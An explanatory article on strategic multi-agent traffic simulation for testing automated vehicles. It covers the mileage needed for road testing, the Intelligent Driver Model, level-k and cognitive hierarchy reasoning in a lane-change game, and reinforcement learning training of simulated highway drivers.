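# Strategic multi-agent traffic simulation for testing autonomous driving on crowded highways

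## Why automated vehicles are tested in simulated traffic, and how that traffic decides

Strategic multi-agent traffic simulation tests automated vehicles on a computer before they drive among people. A simulated road holds one vehicle under test and many others, which choose speeds and lanes that respond well to what they expect the drivers around them to do. In most other simulators, the surrounding cars follow fixed formulas or repeat recorded journeys. The difference matters most on a crowded highway, where a car changing lanes needs a gap that other drivers may open, ignore or close.

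### Why road testing is not enough

The obvious way to find out whether an automated vehicle is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. For fatal crashes this takes a very long time, because they are rare. Suppose the vehicle has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile. The chance that it completes n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, then a clean record over n miles is good evidence that the true rate is lower than F. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

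$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F},$$

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for a tiny F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. Read the other way round, n miles without a death give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the death rate. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to the US human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

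If one death occurs during testing, the same method requires roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate takes even more driving than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, which means 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. The human benchmark has hardly changed since then. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a press release from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, gives an estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024.

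One fleet is now close to the 275 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough to compare rates of common events, and the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage still too small to detect a difference in the areas it serves. The total also pools many software releases, and the comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven few freeway miles. These figures therefore provide little evidence about any one version of the software, and even less about how that version would merge on a busy highway.

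An automated vehicle affects how the drivers around it move, so a developer cannot test new planning software against old recordings of those drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) concludes that every change to the planning software would require collecting new data on the same enormous scale. The paper allows one exception, a simulator that reproduces the full variety of human driving, including reckless driving.

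### What a simulated test consists of

The test vehicle, often called the ego vehicle in the literature, is the one whose driving is being evaluated. All other simulated vehicles are the background traffic. Every simulated driver has a policy, a rule that maps what the driver observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. On a highway, the actions might be only holding speed, accelerating, braking and changing lanes. An automated vehicle's planner chooses its path and speed, and in most of the tests discussed here, the planner supplies the policy being tested.

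Engineers write some policies by hand and obtain others by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. For example, a crash may lower the reward and speed may raise it. Over many trials, the program shifts towards the actions that have led to more reward in the long run.

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path through a recorded scene, and the tester measures how far it departs from what a human driver did there. In a closed-loop simulation, the test vehicle follows its proposed path, and its actions change what it meets next. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) points out that several studies have found no correlation between open-loop scores and real driving performance. Closed-loop testing has therefore become the usual choice for planners, but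 it needs a model to compute the other vehicles' responses, and the quality of the test depends on that model.

### One gap, and the cars around it

Simulators can control background traffic in four ways: all vehicles replay a recording, all vehicles follow rules, one or two vehicles are strategic while the rest follow rules, or nearly every vehicle is strategic. The following scene illustrates the differences. On a three-lane highway in dense traffic, the test vehicle drives in the right lane at 18 metres per second (65 km/h) and plans to move into the middle lane. Two cars in the middle lane both drive at 20 metres per second, with a 45-metre gap between them. The test vehicle is 5 metres long and travels alongside this gap, with its rear bumper 15 metres ahead of the front bumper of the rear car, called the follower.

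Under log replay, the follower repeats a recorded trajectory whatever the test vehicle does. Nobody moved into the gap in the recording, so if the test vehicle moves over and stays at 18 metres per second, the follower continues at 20 and runs into it after seven and a half seconds, which no attentive driver would do. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) built the widely used nuPlan benchmark from 1,282 hours of real driving. In *Towards learning-based planning*, they note that a replayed scene quickly diverges once the planner departs from the log, and they added responsive vehicles partly to reduce such false collisions. Replay is a near-perfect copy of real traffic as long as the test vehicle does what the human driver did, but testers learn least about the vehicle in that case.

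In rule-following traffic, vehicles respond to others through fixed formulas, usually by keeping a gap to the car ahead, but the formulas don't model other drivers' choices. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move other vehicles by such simple rules or by replay. The standard rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

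### The car-following formula and the next lane

The IDM dates from 2000, when Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed v, its gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv, which is positive when the gap is shrinking:

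$$dv/dt = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

The term with v₀, the desired speed, reduces the acceleration as the car approaches that speed. The last term in the bracket brakes the car, and grows as the actual gap s falls further below the desired gap s\*. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and an allowance for closing speed. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and the comfortable deceleration. Treiber and colleagues used v₀ = 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), T = 1.6 s, a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s², δ = 4 and s₀ = 2 m.

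Put the follower into the formula while the test vehicle is still in the right lane. The car ahead drives at the same speed, so Δv = 0 and the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.6 = 34 metres. The acceleration is

$$0.73\left[1 - \left(\frac{20}{33.3}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{34}{45}\right)^2\right] = 0.73\,(1 - 0.13 - 0.57) \approx 0.22 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

Over a simulation step of a tenth of a second, the follower speeds up from 20 to 20.02 metres per second, slowly closing the gap that the test vehicle needs. It would do the same even if the test vehicle had its indicator on or its wheels almost on the lane marking, because the formula has no term for a car in the next lane.

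When the test vehicle crosses over, s drops from 45 to 15 metres and Δv rises from 0 to 2 as soon as the simulator counts it as the car ahead. The desired gap grows to about 52 metres, and the formula returns −8.2 m/s², which is nearly five times the comfortable deceleration and close to the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road. Hagedorn and colleagues report the same pattern in nuPlan, where IDM vehicles ignore an attempted lane change and then brake too hard if the other car merges anyway.

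Treiber and colleagues described their car-following formula as a single-lane model and restricted their study to phenomena for which lane changes are not important. It worked well within those limits, and by adjusting only the time headway T, they qualitatively reproduced several complex kinds of congestion. Problems arise when the same formula controls the background vehicles in a merging test, where lane changes do matter. Programmers often add a separate rule, such as MOBIL, to decide when a background vehicle should change lanes, but this does not alter the car-following formula.

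Simulated traffic that follows a formula can make a planner under test look better or worse than it is. A planner that forces its way into small gaps succeeds because the follower brakes as hard as the formula demands and never competes for the space. A planner that signals and waits for someone to make room may wait for the whole run.

### Reactive and strategic drivers

The follower in this example is reactive, meaning that its motion depends on what other vehicles do. It is not strategic, because its motion was not derived as a good response to what other drivers are likely to do next. The IDM has some foresight, since a car approaching a stationary obstacle brakes early enough to stop in time, but this foresight is based on distances and speeds and doesn't involve predicting other drivers' choices.

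A strategic follower would compare its options, which might be to ease off, hold its speed or accelerate, and take the one with the highest expected reward, given an assumption about how the test vehicle will behave. An action or a whole policy chosen this way is called a best response. If the follower assumes that the test vehicle will move over in about three seconds, easing off seems to sacrifice little reward. Slowing by 1 m/s² over those three seconds brings the follower down to 17 m/s, and when the test vehicle arrives 13.5 metres ahead of it, the IDM formula would give a deceleration of only about 1.2 m/s² instead of 8.2 m/s². If the follower assumes that the test vehicle gives up whenever the gap shrinks, accelerating may bring a higher reward, so the follower closes the gap on purpose. The follower can therefore take opposite actions from identical starting positions and speeds,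 depending only on what it assumes about the test vehicle.

Words like "expect" are shorthand here. A simulated driver need not reason about other drivers on the road, because an assumption about their behaviour can be built in earlier, when a program computes the policy. The finished policy maps observations to actions, as the IDM does. But the policy is a best response to the assumed behaviour of other drivers, so it can change when that assumption changes, whereas the IDM formula stays the same whoever is driving nearby.

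A newer type of background traffic learns to imitate recorded human drivers. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses one such model, SMART, which predicts the next short piece of motion for every vehicle from the recent motion of all of them. A SMART vehicle can respond to a car in the next lane, and may well copy behavior that came from human anticipation. It is still reactive, not strategic in the sense used here, because it is trained to predict motion accurately rather than to achieve a good outcome for the driver.

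### From one strategic neighbour to a road full of them

Suppose only the follower is strategic and every other background vehicle runs the IDM. The test vehicle and the follower now compete for the gap, and the follower may yield or refuse. The other vehicles behave as simply as before. The car behind the follower slows down whenever the follower does, and no car in the left lane tries to take the same gap. In other set-ups, the test vehicle is the strategic one, and it plans against neighbours that follow fixed formulas.

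Computation is one reason for modeling only one or two vehicles as decision makers. Some highway studies treat a lane change as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, observe that such games become hard to solve with more than three players, especially when each player makes many successive moves. Their simulator handles up to 30 vehicles and treats them all as decision makers at once, rather than predicting one vehicle's decisions while the rest follow fixed laws of motion. It avoids solving one large game by limiting how deeply each driver reasons about the others, an approach called level-k reasoning.

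When nearly all vehicles are strategic, the same lane change affects vehicles further away. The follower may slow down to make room, and the driver behind it, anticipating that it might, may already be moving into the left lane, taking the space the follower could have escaped into. A car in the left lane may also head for the gap from the other side, so that two vehicles enter it at once. A planner that copes with one strategic neighbour can still fail here, because several reasonable decisions can conflict.

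### Whose verdict to trust

There is good reason to suspect that a driving policy's test results depend on the kind of traffic it meets. If they do, testers need to know which results to trust. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a planner may look robust in IDM traffic merely because it has adapted to the narrow assumptions of that model. The risk is greatest for planners trained by reinforcement learning in the same IDM traffic that is later used to test them.

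Simulated traffic that exposes more failures is not necessarily closer to real traffic. Strategic drivers might close gaps that people leave open, causing a planner to fail when it would have done well on the road. They might also cooperate more smoothly than people do, allowing a bad planner to pass. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* makes an exception for realistic simulators, but warns that validating one is even harder than building a safe automated vehicle.

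## Levels of reasoning in a lane-change conflict

A strategic driver must predict what other drivers will do, and those drivers may be doing the same. Suppose the follower slows down because it expects the test vehicle to merge, while the test vehicle waits because it expects the follower to close the gap. Both have responded sensibly to a wrong guess. To guess better, each would have to consider what the other expects, then what the other thinks it expects, and so on indefinitely.

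Level-k reasoning stops the chain after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule and ignores how others might decide. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to traffic in which everyone else is level 0. In general, a level-k driver chooses the best response assuming everyone else is level k−1. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle on the road. A level-0 driver brakes hard without considering the car behind. A level-1 driver expects the car behind to brake just as reflexively, and perhaps too late, so it changes lanes instead. A level-2 driver plans for neighbours who may swerve like this.

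### Where the levels come from

Economists use level-k models to explain how people play games that are new to them. In one such game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a level-1 player picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and therefore picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Continuing this reasoning forever leads to 0, the prediction of standard game theory. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that real groups typically average between 20 and 35. In experiments reviewed in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), guesses cluster at the level-1, level-2 and level-3 numbers. When the experimenters replace two thirds with another fraction,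 the clusters shift as level-k models predict.

Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, looked for such types of player in games with three options each. Their analysis assigned 38 of 40 participants to a single type with at least 90% probability, but only one of the 38 was a level-2 player. Seventeen belonged to a "worldly" type, which expects a mixture of level-1 players and players who follow standard game theory. Crawford and colleagues suspect that this flexible type overfits the data. They describe a later experiment with clearer results, in which 88 people each played 16 guessing games with a wide range of possible answers. In at least seven of the games, 43 of them gave exactly the answers that one type would give: 20 were level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3, and eight followed equilibrium theory. The experimenters left 33 people unclassified, mostly because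 their choices had no discernible structure.

Very few people in these experiments play at level 0. It is mainly what level-1 players assume about everyone else, and researchers usually model it as a random choice. But a traffic simulator puts level-0 cars on the road. Random choices would make them brake and swerve for no reason, so engineers may prefer to give them a simple but reasonable rule.

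Level-k models don't predict best in every game either. In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009) tested several theories on coordination games, in which players gain by matching one another's choices. Level-k models usually did better than other models of individual reasoning, but predicting that everyone would settle on the equilibrium that pays the most was usually more accurate.

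### Two cars and one empty lane

An invented example makes the consequences for testing easy to calculate. Two cars drive side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane highway, with an empty space between them in the middle lane. At the same moment, each driver chooses to move into that space or to stay. Staying pays 0. Moving pays 1 if the other driver stays, but if both move, each loses 10. When the other driver moves with probability q, the expected payoff of moving is

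$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\times(-10) = 1 - 11q.$$

Moving is worthwhile only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%.

We assume a level-0 driver always stays in its lane, which is a fair simplification of the level-0 rule in Li and colleagues' simulator, where the driver brakes for the car ahead but never changes lanes. A level-1 driver expects the other car to stay, so it moves, while a level-2 driver expects the other car to move, so it stays. The pattern continues, with every odd level moving and every even level staying.

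A level-1 test vehicle earns 1 in every encounter when all other traffic is level-0, and a million trials would produce no collisions. Some highway simulations use a mix of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers. Only the level-1 drivers in this mix change lanes, so the test vehicle gets the lane to itself in 40% of encounters and collides in the other 60%. Its expected payoff is 0.4(1) + 0.6(−10) = −5.6, and it would collide in every encounter if all the other drivers were level-1.

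The policy is the same in all three tests, and it is correct given its assumption about other drivers. Albaba and Yildiz (2020) point out in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* that a level-k driver performs optimally against level k−1 but may not against any other level. A planner trained and tested in the same rule-following traffic is in much the same position as this level-1 driver.

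Drivers that reason at a higher level don't necessarily drive better. The level-2 driver never collides in these tests because it never changes lanes. In traffic made up entirely of level-0 drivers, it passes up a free space every time, yet it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only collisions. The level-3 driver behaves exactly like the level-1 driver and has the same collisions.

The tester's choice of level-0 rule also determines which higher levels are aggressive. If level-0 drivers moved half the time, as in the usual laboratory model, a level-1 driver would expect 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 from moving and would stay. Level 2 would then move and level 3 would stay, reversing the sequence.

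Another weakness is that the level-1 driver ignores the stakes. The driver is certain that the other car will stay, so it moves whether the penalty for a collision is 10 or 10,000. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in their two-player example, where the predicted choices stay the same over a wide range of payoffs. They suggest adding random errors that become less likely the more they reduce a player's payoff, but they doubt that this would be enough.

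### Expecting a mixture of levels

It seems odd for a level-3 driver to believe that every other driver on the highway is level 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model, Camerer and colleagues replace this belief with a mixture. A level-k player expects to meet players of all lower levels, in their true proportions relative to one another, but overlooks anyone who reasons as deeply as it does or more so. If f(h) is the share of level-h players in the whole population, a level-k player believes that the share is

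$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{f(0)+f(1)+\dots+f(k-1)} \quad \text{for } h<k.$$

The shares follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. Each share is τ/k times the one before it, so high levels quickly become rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory, since each extra step requires all the calculations of the steps below it. They suggest τ = 1.5 as a reasonable value for many games, which gives 0.22, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.13 for the first four shares.

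With these weights, a level-2 driver expects 40% of the others to be level 0 and 60% level 1. A level-3 driver expects 28% level 0, 41% level 1 and 31% level 2. The table shows both models applied to the two cars, again assuming that level-0 drivers always stay.

| Level | Share of population (τ = 1.5) | Payoff expected from moving, level-k | Choice | Payoff expected from moving, cognitive hierarchy | Choice |
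|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | stay | – | stay |
| 1 | 33% | 1 | move | 1 | move |
| 2 | 25% | −10 | stay | −5.6 | stay |
| 3 | 13% | 1 | move | −3.6 | stay |

The alternation has disappeared, and every driver from level 2 upwards stays. A level-3 driver still expects to meet many level-1 drivers, and moving would be worthwhile only if their share fell below 1/11. It never does, because level 1 makes up a third of the whole population. The aggressive level-3 driver resulted from the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level lower, and such a driver may not exist on a real road.

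Camerer and colleagues reject that assumption partly because of a similar pattern in market-entry games, where several firms decide at once whether to enter a market with limited room. Under the one-level-lower rule, firms at odd and even levels make opposite choices, and on average the model predicts a jump in entry once the market has room for half the firms. But in experiments, entry rises smoothly as room increases.

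Crawford and colleagues reply that random errors could also smooth out the jump. They add that in experiments where people had to look up hidden payoffs, the recorded searches fitted level-k reasoning better than the cognitive hierarchy, which requires more information. By 2012, no study had clearly distinguished the two models using people's decisions alone. A simulator's designers can reasonably use either model, but their choice would make the level-3 drivers that a test vehicle meets quite different.

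The value of 1.5 is also uncertain for traffic. Camerer and colleagues estimated an average of only 0.73 steps across the entry games, which resemble two cars competing for one space more closely than most of the other games do. At that average, nearly half the players would be level 0. This would change little in the two-car example, because drivers from level 2 upwards would still stay, and the share of level-1 drivers, the only ones who move, would rise from 33% to 35%.

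### Equilibrium, leaders and followers

Game theorists more often stop the chain of guesses by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The two-car game has three. In two, one car moves and the other stays. In the third, both drivers choose at random, each moving with probability 1/11. At that probability, moving and staying both give the other driver an expected payoff of 0, so neither driver has a reason to change.

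In this third, mixed equilibrium, both cars move in 1 of 121 encounters (0.8%), and exactly one takes the space in about 17%. When drivers are paired at random from the 10/60/30 mix, both move in 36% of encounters and exactly one takes the space in 48%. Crawford and colleagues analyse a related game in which different levels also help players avoid making the same choice, because a level-2 player gives way to a level-1 player without any communication. In their game, a clash is no worse for the players than both staying out. On a highway, the same mix of levels completes more lane changes than the equilibrium but also causes far more collisions.

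People can reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone only if everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They must also know one another's beliefs about what each will do. Crawford and colleagues consider this implausible in many unfamiliar games, but they accept that people with enough experience of similar games tend to reach equilibrium through learning. When groups repeat the number-guessing game, for example, their average guess gets close to 0.

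Most of the evidence for level-k reasoning comes from people's first attempts at a game, but most drivers have changed lanes thousands of times. This is a serious argument for using equilibrium models in traffic. However, experience need not lead to the mixed equilibrium. Drivers in one place might learn that the car on the left gives way, while drivers elsewhere learn the opposite, so developers would need data to decide which habit to simulate.

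A Stackelberg model resolves the conflict by making one driver the leader and the other the follower. In the two-car game, the leader moves and the follower stays, so they never collide. This works only if both drivers agree on who leads. If both think they are the leader, both move and lose 10, and if both think they are the follower, each waits for the other to go first.

The approaches also differ in how fast the computation grows. Li and colleagues give each driver seven possible actions, so at each moment two drivers have 49 combinations, three have 343, and thirty have about 2 × 10²⁵. Over five successive moves, even two drivers have about 280 million sequences. Good algorithms don't check every one, but a Nash solution still requires all the strategies to fit together, because changing one driver's strategy can change every other driver's best response. A Stackelberg leader has to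 work out the followers' responses to each of its possible moves. Albaba and Yildiz consider multi-move Stackelberg games quite complex with more than two drivers.

Level-k models avoid this by solving the levels in order. While a program computes the level-2 policy, all the other cars use the finished level-1 policy, so only one driver's behaviour is unknown. Every level-2 car can then use the result. Adding cars slows each simulation step but doesn't add another strategy to solve for. The drawback is that drivers' beliefs about one another can be wrong, as they were when the level-1 driver met its own copies.

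### When drivers disagree about how others reason

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, object that all three approaches depend on common knowledge. An automated vehicle that plans with a Nash model relies on other road users being rational and expecting it to be rational too. A Stackelberg model relies on them accepting the roles of leader and follower, and a level-k model relies on everyone agreeing on who reasons at which level. Yet people appear to reason in different ways, and a car and the drivers around it have no obvious way to reach such an agreement.

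The objection is strongest when a level-k model controls the automated vehicle itself, because the vehicle has to guess other people's levels correctly. It is weaker when the model controls the background traffic, because simulated drivers can hold false beliefs about one another, and the resulting conflicts may be what a tester wants to see. The tester must still choose which levels to include and in what proportions. In the two-car game, changing only these proportions lowered the level-1 driver's result from 1 to −5.6.

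As an alternative for planning, Sarkar and colleagues propose a "robust" driver that starts with several models of how another driver might behave. Some models are strategic and others are simple rules, and each comes in more and less cautious versions. The robust driver discards any version that doesn't fit what the other car has done so far. It then picks the action whose worst result across the remaining versions is best.

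Sarkar and colleagues compared their models with 1,678 encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles at intersections in Canada and Germany. Depending on the location and type of turn, the robust model matched 52–67% of the human decisions and their level-1 model matched 51–65%. An older level-k model with random errors matched 18–44%. A non-strategic rule of giving way whenever waiting seems safe enough matched 82–92%, more than any of these models. They don't find this surprising, since most turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic. The models could also adjust each driver's level of caution to fit the observed choice, which makes high match rates easier to achieve. Traffic rules largely settle who goes first at such turns, so these results provide little evidence about two cars heading for the same middle lane.

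In a simplified version of the two-car game, a robust driver that considers levels 0, 1 and 2 possible will stay at first, because the other car might be level 1. If the other car also stays, the robust driver can rule out level 1 and move at the next opportunity. This works well against levels 0 and 2. But if both cars have robust drivers, both stay, rule out level 1, and then move into the space together, because neither considered that the other might also be a robust driver.

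## Training simulated drivers one level at a time

In the two-car game, a line of arithmetic gives each level's best response. A driver in dense traffic makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes what the surrounding cars do next, so nobody can work out the best response by hand. Simulator designers use reinforcement learning to find it, one level at a time. Albaba and Yildiz proceed in these steps:

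1. Write a level-0 rule by hand.
2. Fill a simulated road with level-0 cars and add one learner, which at first picks every action with equal probability.
3. Run thousands of short simulations, called episodes, and keep adjusting the learner's policy until its average reward stops rising.
4. Freeze the finished policy, which is now the level-1 driver.
5. Fill the road with copies of the level-1 driver, add a new learner and train it in the same way to get the level-2 driver. Repeat for higher levels.

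### One learner among frozen drivers

If every car on the road learned at the same time, each would be adapting to drivers that were changing too. Forcing a way into small gaps might earn a high reward early in training and a low one later, simply because the neighbours had learned to close them. Freezing the other cars' policies removes this problem. Suppose the learner takes action a in traffic situation s, while the other cars take actions b₁, b₂ and so on. The probability that the next situation is s′ is then

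$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\Bigl[\prod_j \pi^{k-1}(b_j\mid s)\Bigr]\,F(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

where π with the superscript k−1 is the frozen policy and F stands for the simulator's laws of motion. Nothing on the right-hand side changes during training. The learner therefore faces a Markov decision process, a standard kind of problem in which the odds of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the chosen action. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, use the same idea to train drivers for a traffic jam, solving one single-driver problem for each new level.

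Freezing a car fixes the rule it uses to choose actions, but its path still depends on the traffic around it. If the learner cuts in, a frozen car behind it can brake or change lanes, but training won't make its driving more cautious in later episodes.

The approach is still in use. *ReWAM* (2026), a planning model for automated vehicles, uses a short chain of levels because solving for an equilibrium among all road users would take too long for real-time decisions.

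Adding levels does not always lead to a stable strategy. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of a seven-player board game, warns that repeated best responses can cycle among strategies, as they do in the two-car game. Strategies that do converge form a Nash equilibrium, but Bouton and colleagues note that convergence is not guaranteed. Designers of highway simulations stop early, on the grounds that people in laboratory games rarely reason beyond two or three levels. Li and colleagues stop at level 2, and Albaba and Yildiz at level 3.

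### The 2016 highway model

Li and colleagues simulate a three-lane highway with speeds between 62 and 98 km/h. Each driver observes the nearest car ahead in its own lane and the nearest cars ahead and behind in the lanes on either side. For each of these five cars, the driver registers whether the distance is close (up to 21 metres), nominal (21 to 42 metres) or far, and whether the car is approaching, keeping its distance or moving away. These ten observations and the driver's own lane each have three possible values, so there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 cases. The categories are deliberately coarse because people judge distances only roughly.

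The list leaves out the driver's own speed and the car directly behind, although the level-1 driver in Li and colleagues' obstacle example changes lanes because of the car behind it.

A driver has seven actions: keep speed and lane, accelerate or brake at 2.5 m/s², accelerate or brake hard at 5 m/s², and move left or right. A lane change takes two seconds at constant speed, and the driver cannot abort it. The simulator forbids a lane change if a car in the target lane is alongside, or close and approaching.

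Under the level-0 rule, a car uses only three of these actions. It brakes if the car ahead is at nominal distance and approaching, or close with the gap unchanged. It brakes hard if the car ahead is close and approaching, and otherwise keeps its speed and lane. Because it never accelerates, a level-0 car that has slowed down stays slow for the rest of the run, even on an empty road.

Situations that look identical to such a driver can differ in important ways, since "nominal" covers both 22 and 41 metres. Standard learning methods may fail when the learner sees only part of the situation. Li and colleagues therefore chose a method designed for this case, published in 1994 by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. For every observation m, the program estimates V(m), the amount by which rewards after m exceed the driver's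 long-run average. A further estimate, Q(m, a), covers only the occasions on which the driver responded to m with action a. If some action has a Q above V, taking it more often should help, so the program shifts the policy slightly:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid m)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a\mid m)+\varepsilon\,\hat\pi(a\mid m).$$

Here π̂ always picks the action with the highest Q, and ε is a small number. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that a small enough shift raises the average reward, and that repeated shifts lead to a local maximum, where the method finds no further improvement but a very different policy might still do better. The proof assumes that the program finishes estimating the values before each shift, but in practice it updates the values and the policy at the same time.

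In the highway model, each shift adds 0.01 to the probability of the best action and then rescales all seven probabilities to sum to 1. The first shift raises that action's probability from one in seven, or 14.3%, to 15.1%. Reaching 90% takes 216 shifts toward the same action. The finished driver still acts partly at random, which can help when one observation covers several different situations. A policy that varies its response can then earn more reward than any policy that always responds in the same way.

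### Braking or changing lane

The reward in each time step is

$$R=w_1c+w_2v+w_3h+w_4e,$$

with weights of 10,000, 5, 1 and 1. The safety term c is −1 if another vehicle enters the driver's safe zone, a box 6 metres long and 2 metres wide, and 0 otherwise. The speed term v is the driver's speed minus 22.2 m/s (80 km/h, the middle of the allowed range), divided by 2.5. The headway term h is −1, 0 or 1 when the car ahead is close, nominal or far. The effort term e is 0 for keeping speed and lane, −5 for hard acceleration or hard braking, and −1 for anything else.

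Suppose a learner drives in the middle lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A car 30 metres ahead is doing 22.2 m/s, and the left lane is clear. With a time step of one second and no safe-zone violation, the rewards for that second are:

| Action | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Speed reward (5v) | Headway | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 25 | 5.56 | 0 | 0 | 5.56 |
| Start changing lane | 25 | 5.56 | 0 | −1 | 4.56 |
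| Brake | 22.5 | 0.56 | 0 | −1 | −0.44 |
| Brake hard | 20 | −4.44 | 0 | −5 | −9.44 |

Doing nothing earns the most in this second, but the gap is shrinking by 2.8 metres per second, and the learner would hit the car ahead within about ten seconds. It therefore has to consider later rewards too. If it brakes and then follows the slower car at 22.2 m/s, it earns 0 per second. In the left lane, it would earn 5.56 per second for speed and 1 for the open road ahead, or about 131 over 20 seconds. The penalty for a violation is 10,000, so changing lanes is worthwhile if the risk of a violation is below roughly 1.3%.

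That risk depends on who else is on the road. Level-0 cars never change lanes, so none will move into the left lane when the learner does. In level-1 traffic, the slow car ahead might be pulling out to overtake too. A learner with the same reward may learn to overtake in level-0 traffic and to brake in level-1 traffic. Li and colleagues describe a run in which a level-2 driver has no car in front of it but doesn't speed up, where a level-1 driver would. They attribute this to a car in the next lane that might move over.

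The risk the learner accepts in this calculation depends heavily on the weights. If the penalty for a violation were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the learner would accept a risk of 13%, and at 100,000 it would accept only 0.13%. Level-k theory doesn't specify which penalty is right. Li and colleagues suggest varying the weights to represent more or less aggressive drivers, so two drivers at the same level can behave quite differently.

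### The 2020 model and its neural network

Albaba and Yildiz gave their drivers a wider view of a five-lane highway. Each driver observes up to nine cars: the one ahead in its own lane, and the nearest ones ahead and behind in each of the two lanes on either side. Each distance and each relative speed again falls into one of three bins. The driver can be in any of the five lanes, so there are 3¹⁸ × 5 cases, or about 1.9 billion. The distance bins come from recordings of the US 101 highway, where about half of all gaps between cars measured 11 to 27 metres. A gap shorter than 11 metres counts as close, and one longer than 27 metres counts as far.

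Training for one level lasts 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each, which gives the learner at most 500,000 observations. It encounters at most one in 3,900 of the possible cases, so a table with a separate entry for every case would stay almost empty.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. The quantity Q(s, a) now stands for the total future reward that the driver can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, the basic form of Q-learning corrects the old estimate:

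$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

The first two terms in the bracket form a new estimate from the reward r that the driver has just received and the value of the best action in the next situation s′. The learning rate α determines how far Q moves towards this estimate. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Albaba and Yildiz set it to 0.975, so a reward 27 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Their network takes an observation and returns a Q value for each of seven actions. The program stores the last 2,000 steps, draws random samples from them, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference between the old and new estimates. Each adjustment also changes the values for similar situations, including many that the learner never meets.

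The learner must also try actions that look poor so far. Under Boltzmann exploration it picks action a with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_i e^{Q(a_i)/T}},$$

where the "temperature" T falls from 50 to 1 during training. If only two actions were available, with values of 10 and 5, the learner would choose the better one 52% of the time at the start and 99% of the time at the end.

The learner trains on a 600-metre ring road with 125 other cars, or one every 24 metres in each lane. This roughly matches the average density in the US 101 recordings. To expose the learner to a wider range of situations, the program cuts the number of other cars to 100 after 1,300 episodes and restores it to 125 after 3,800. Each level took about 20 hours to train on a single personal computer, so levels 1 to 3 took about two and a half days. Albaba and Yildiz also trained a version that receives exact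 distances and speeds instead of binned values, which took about the same time.

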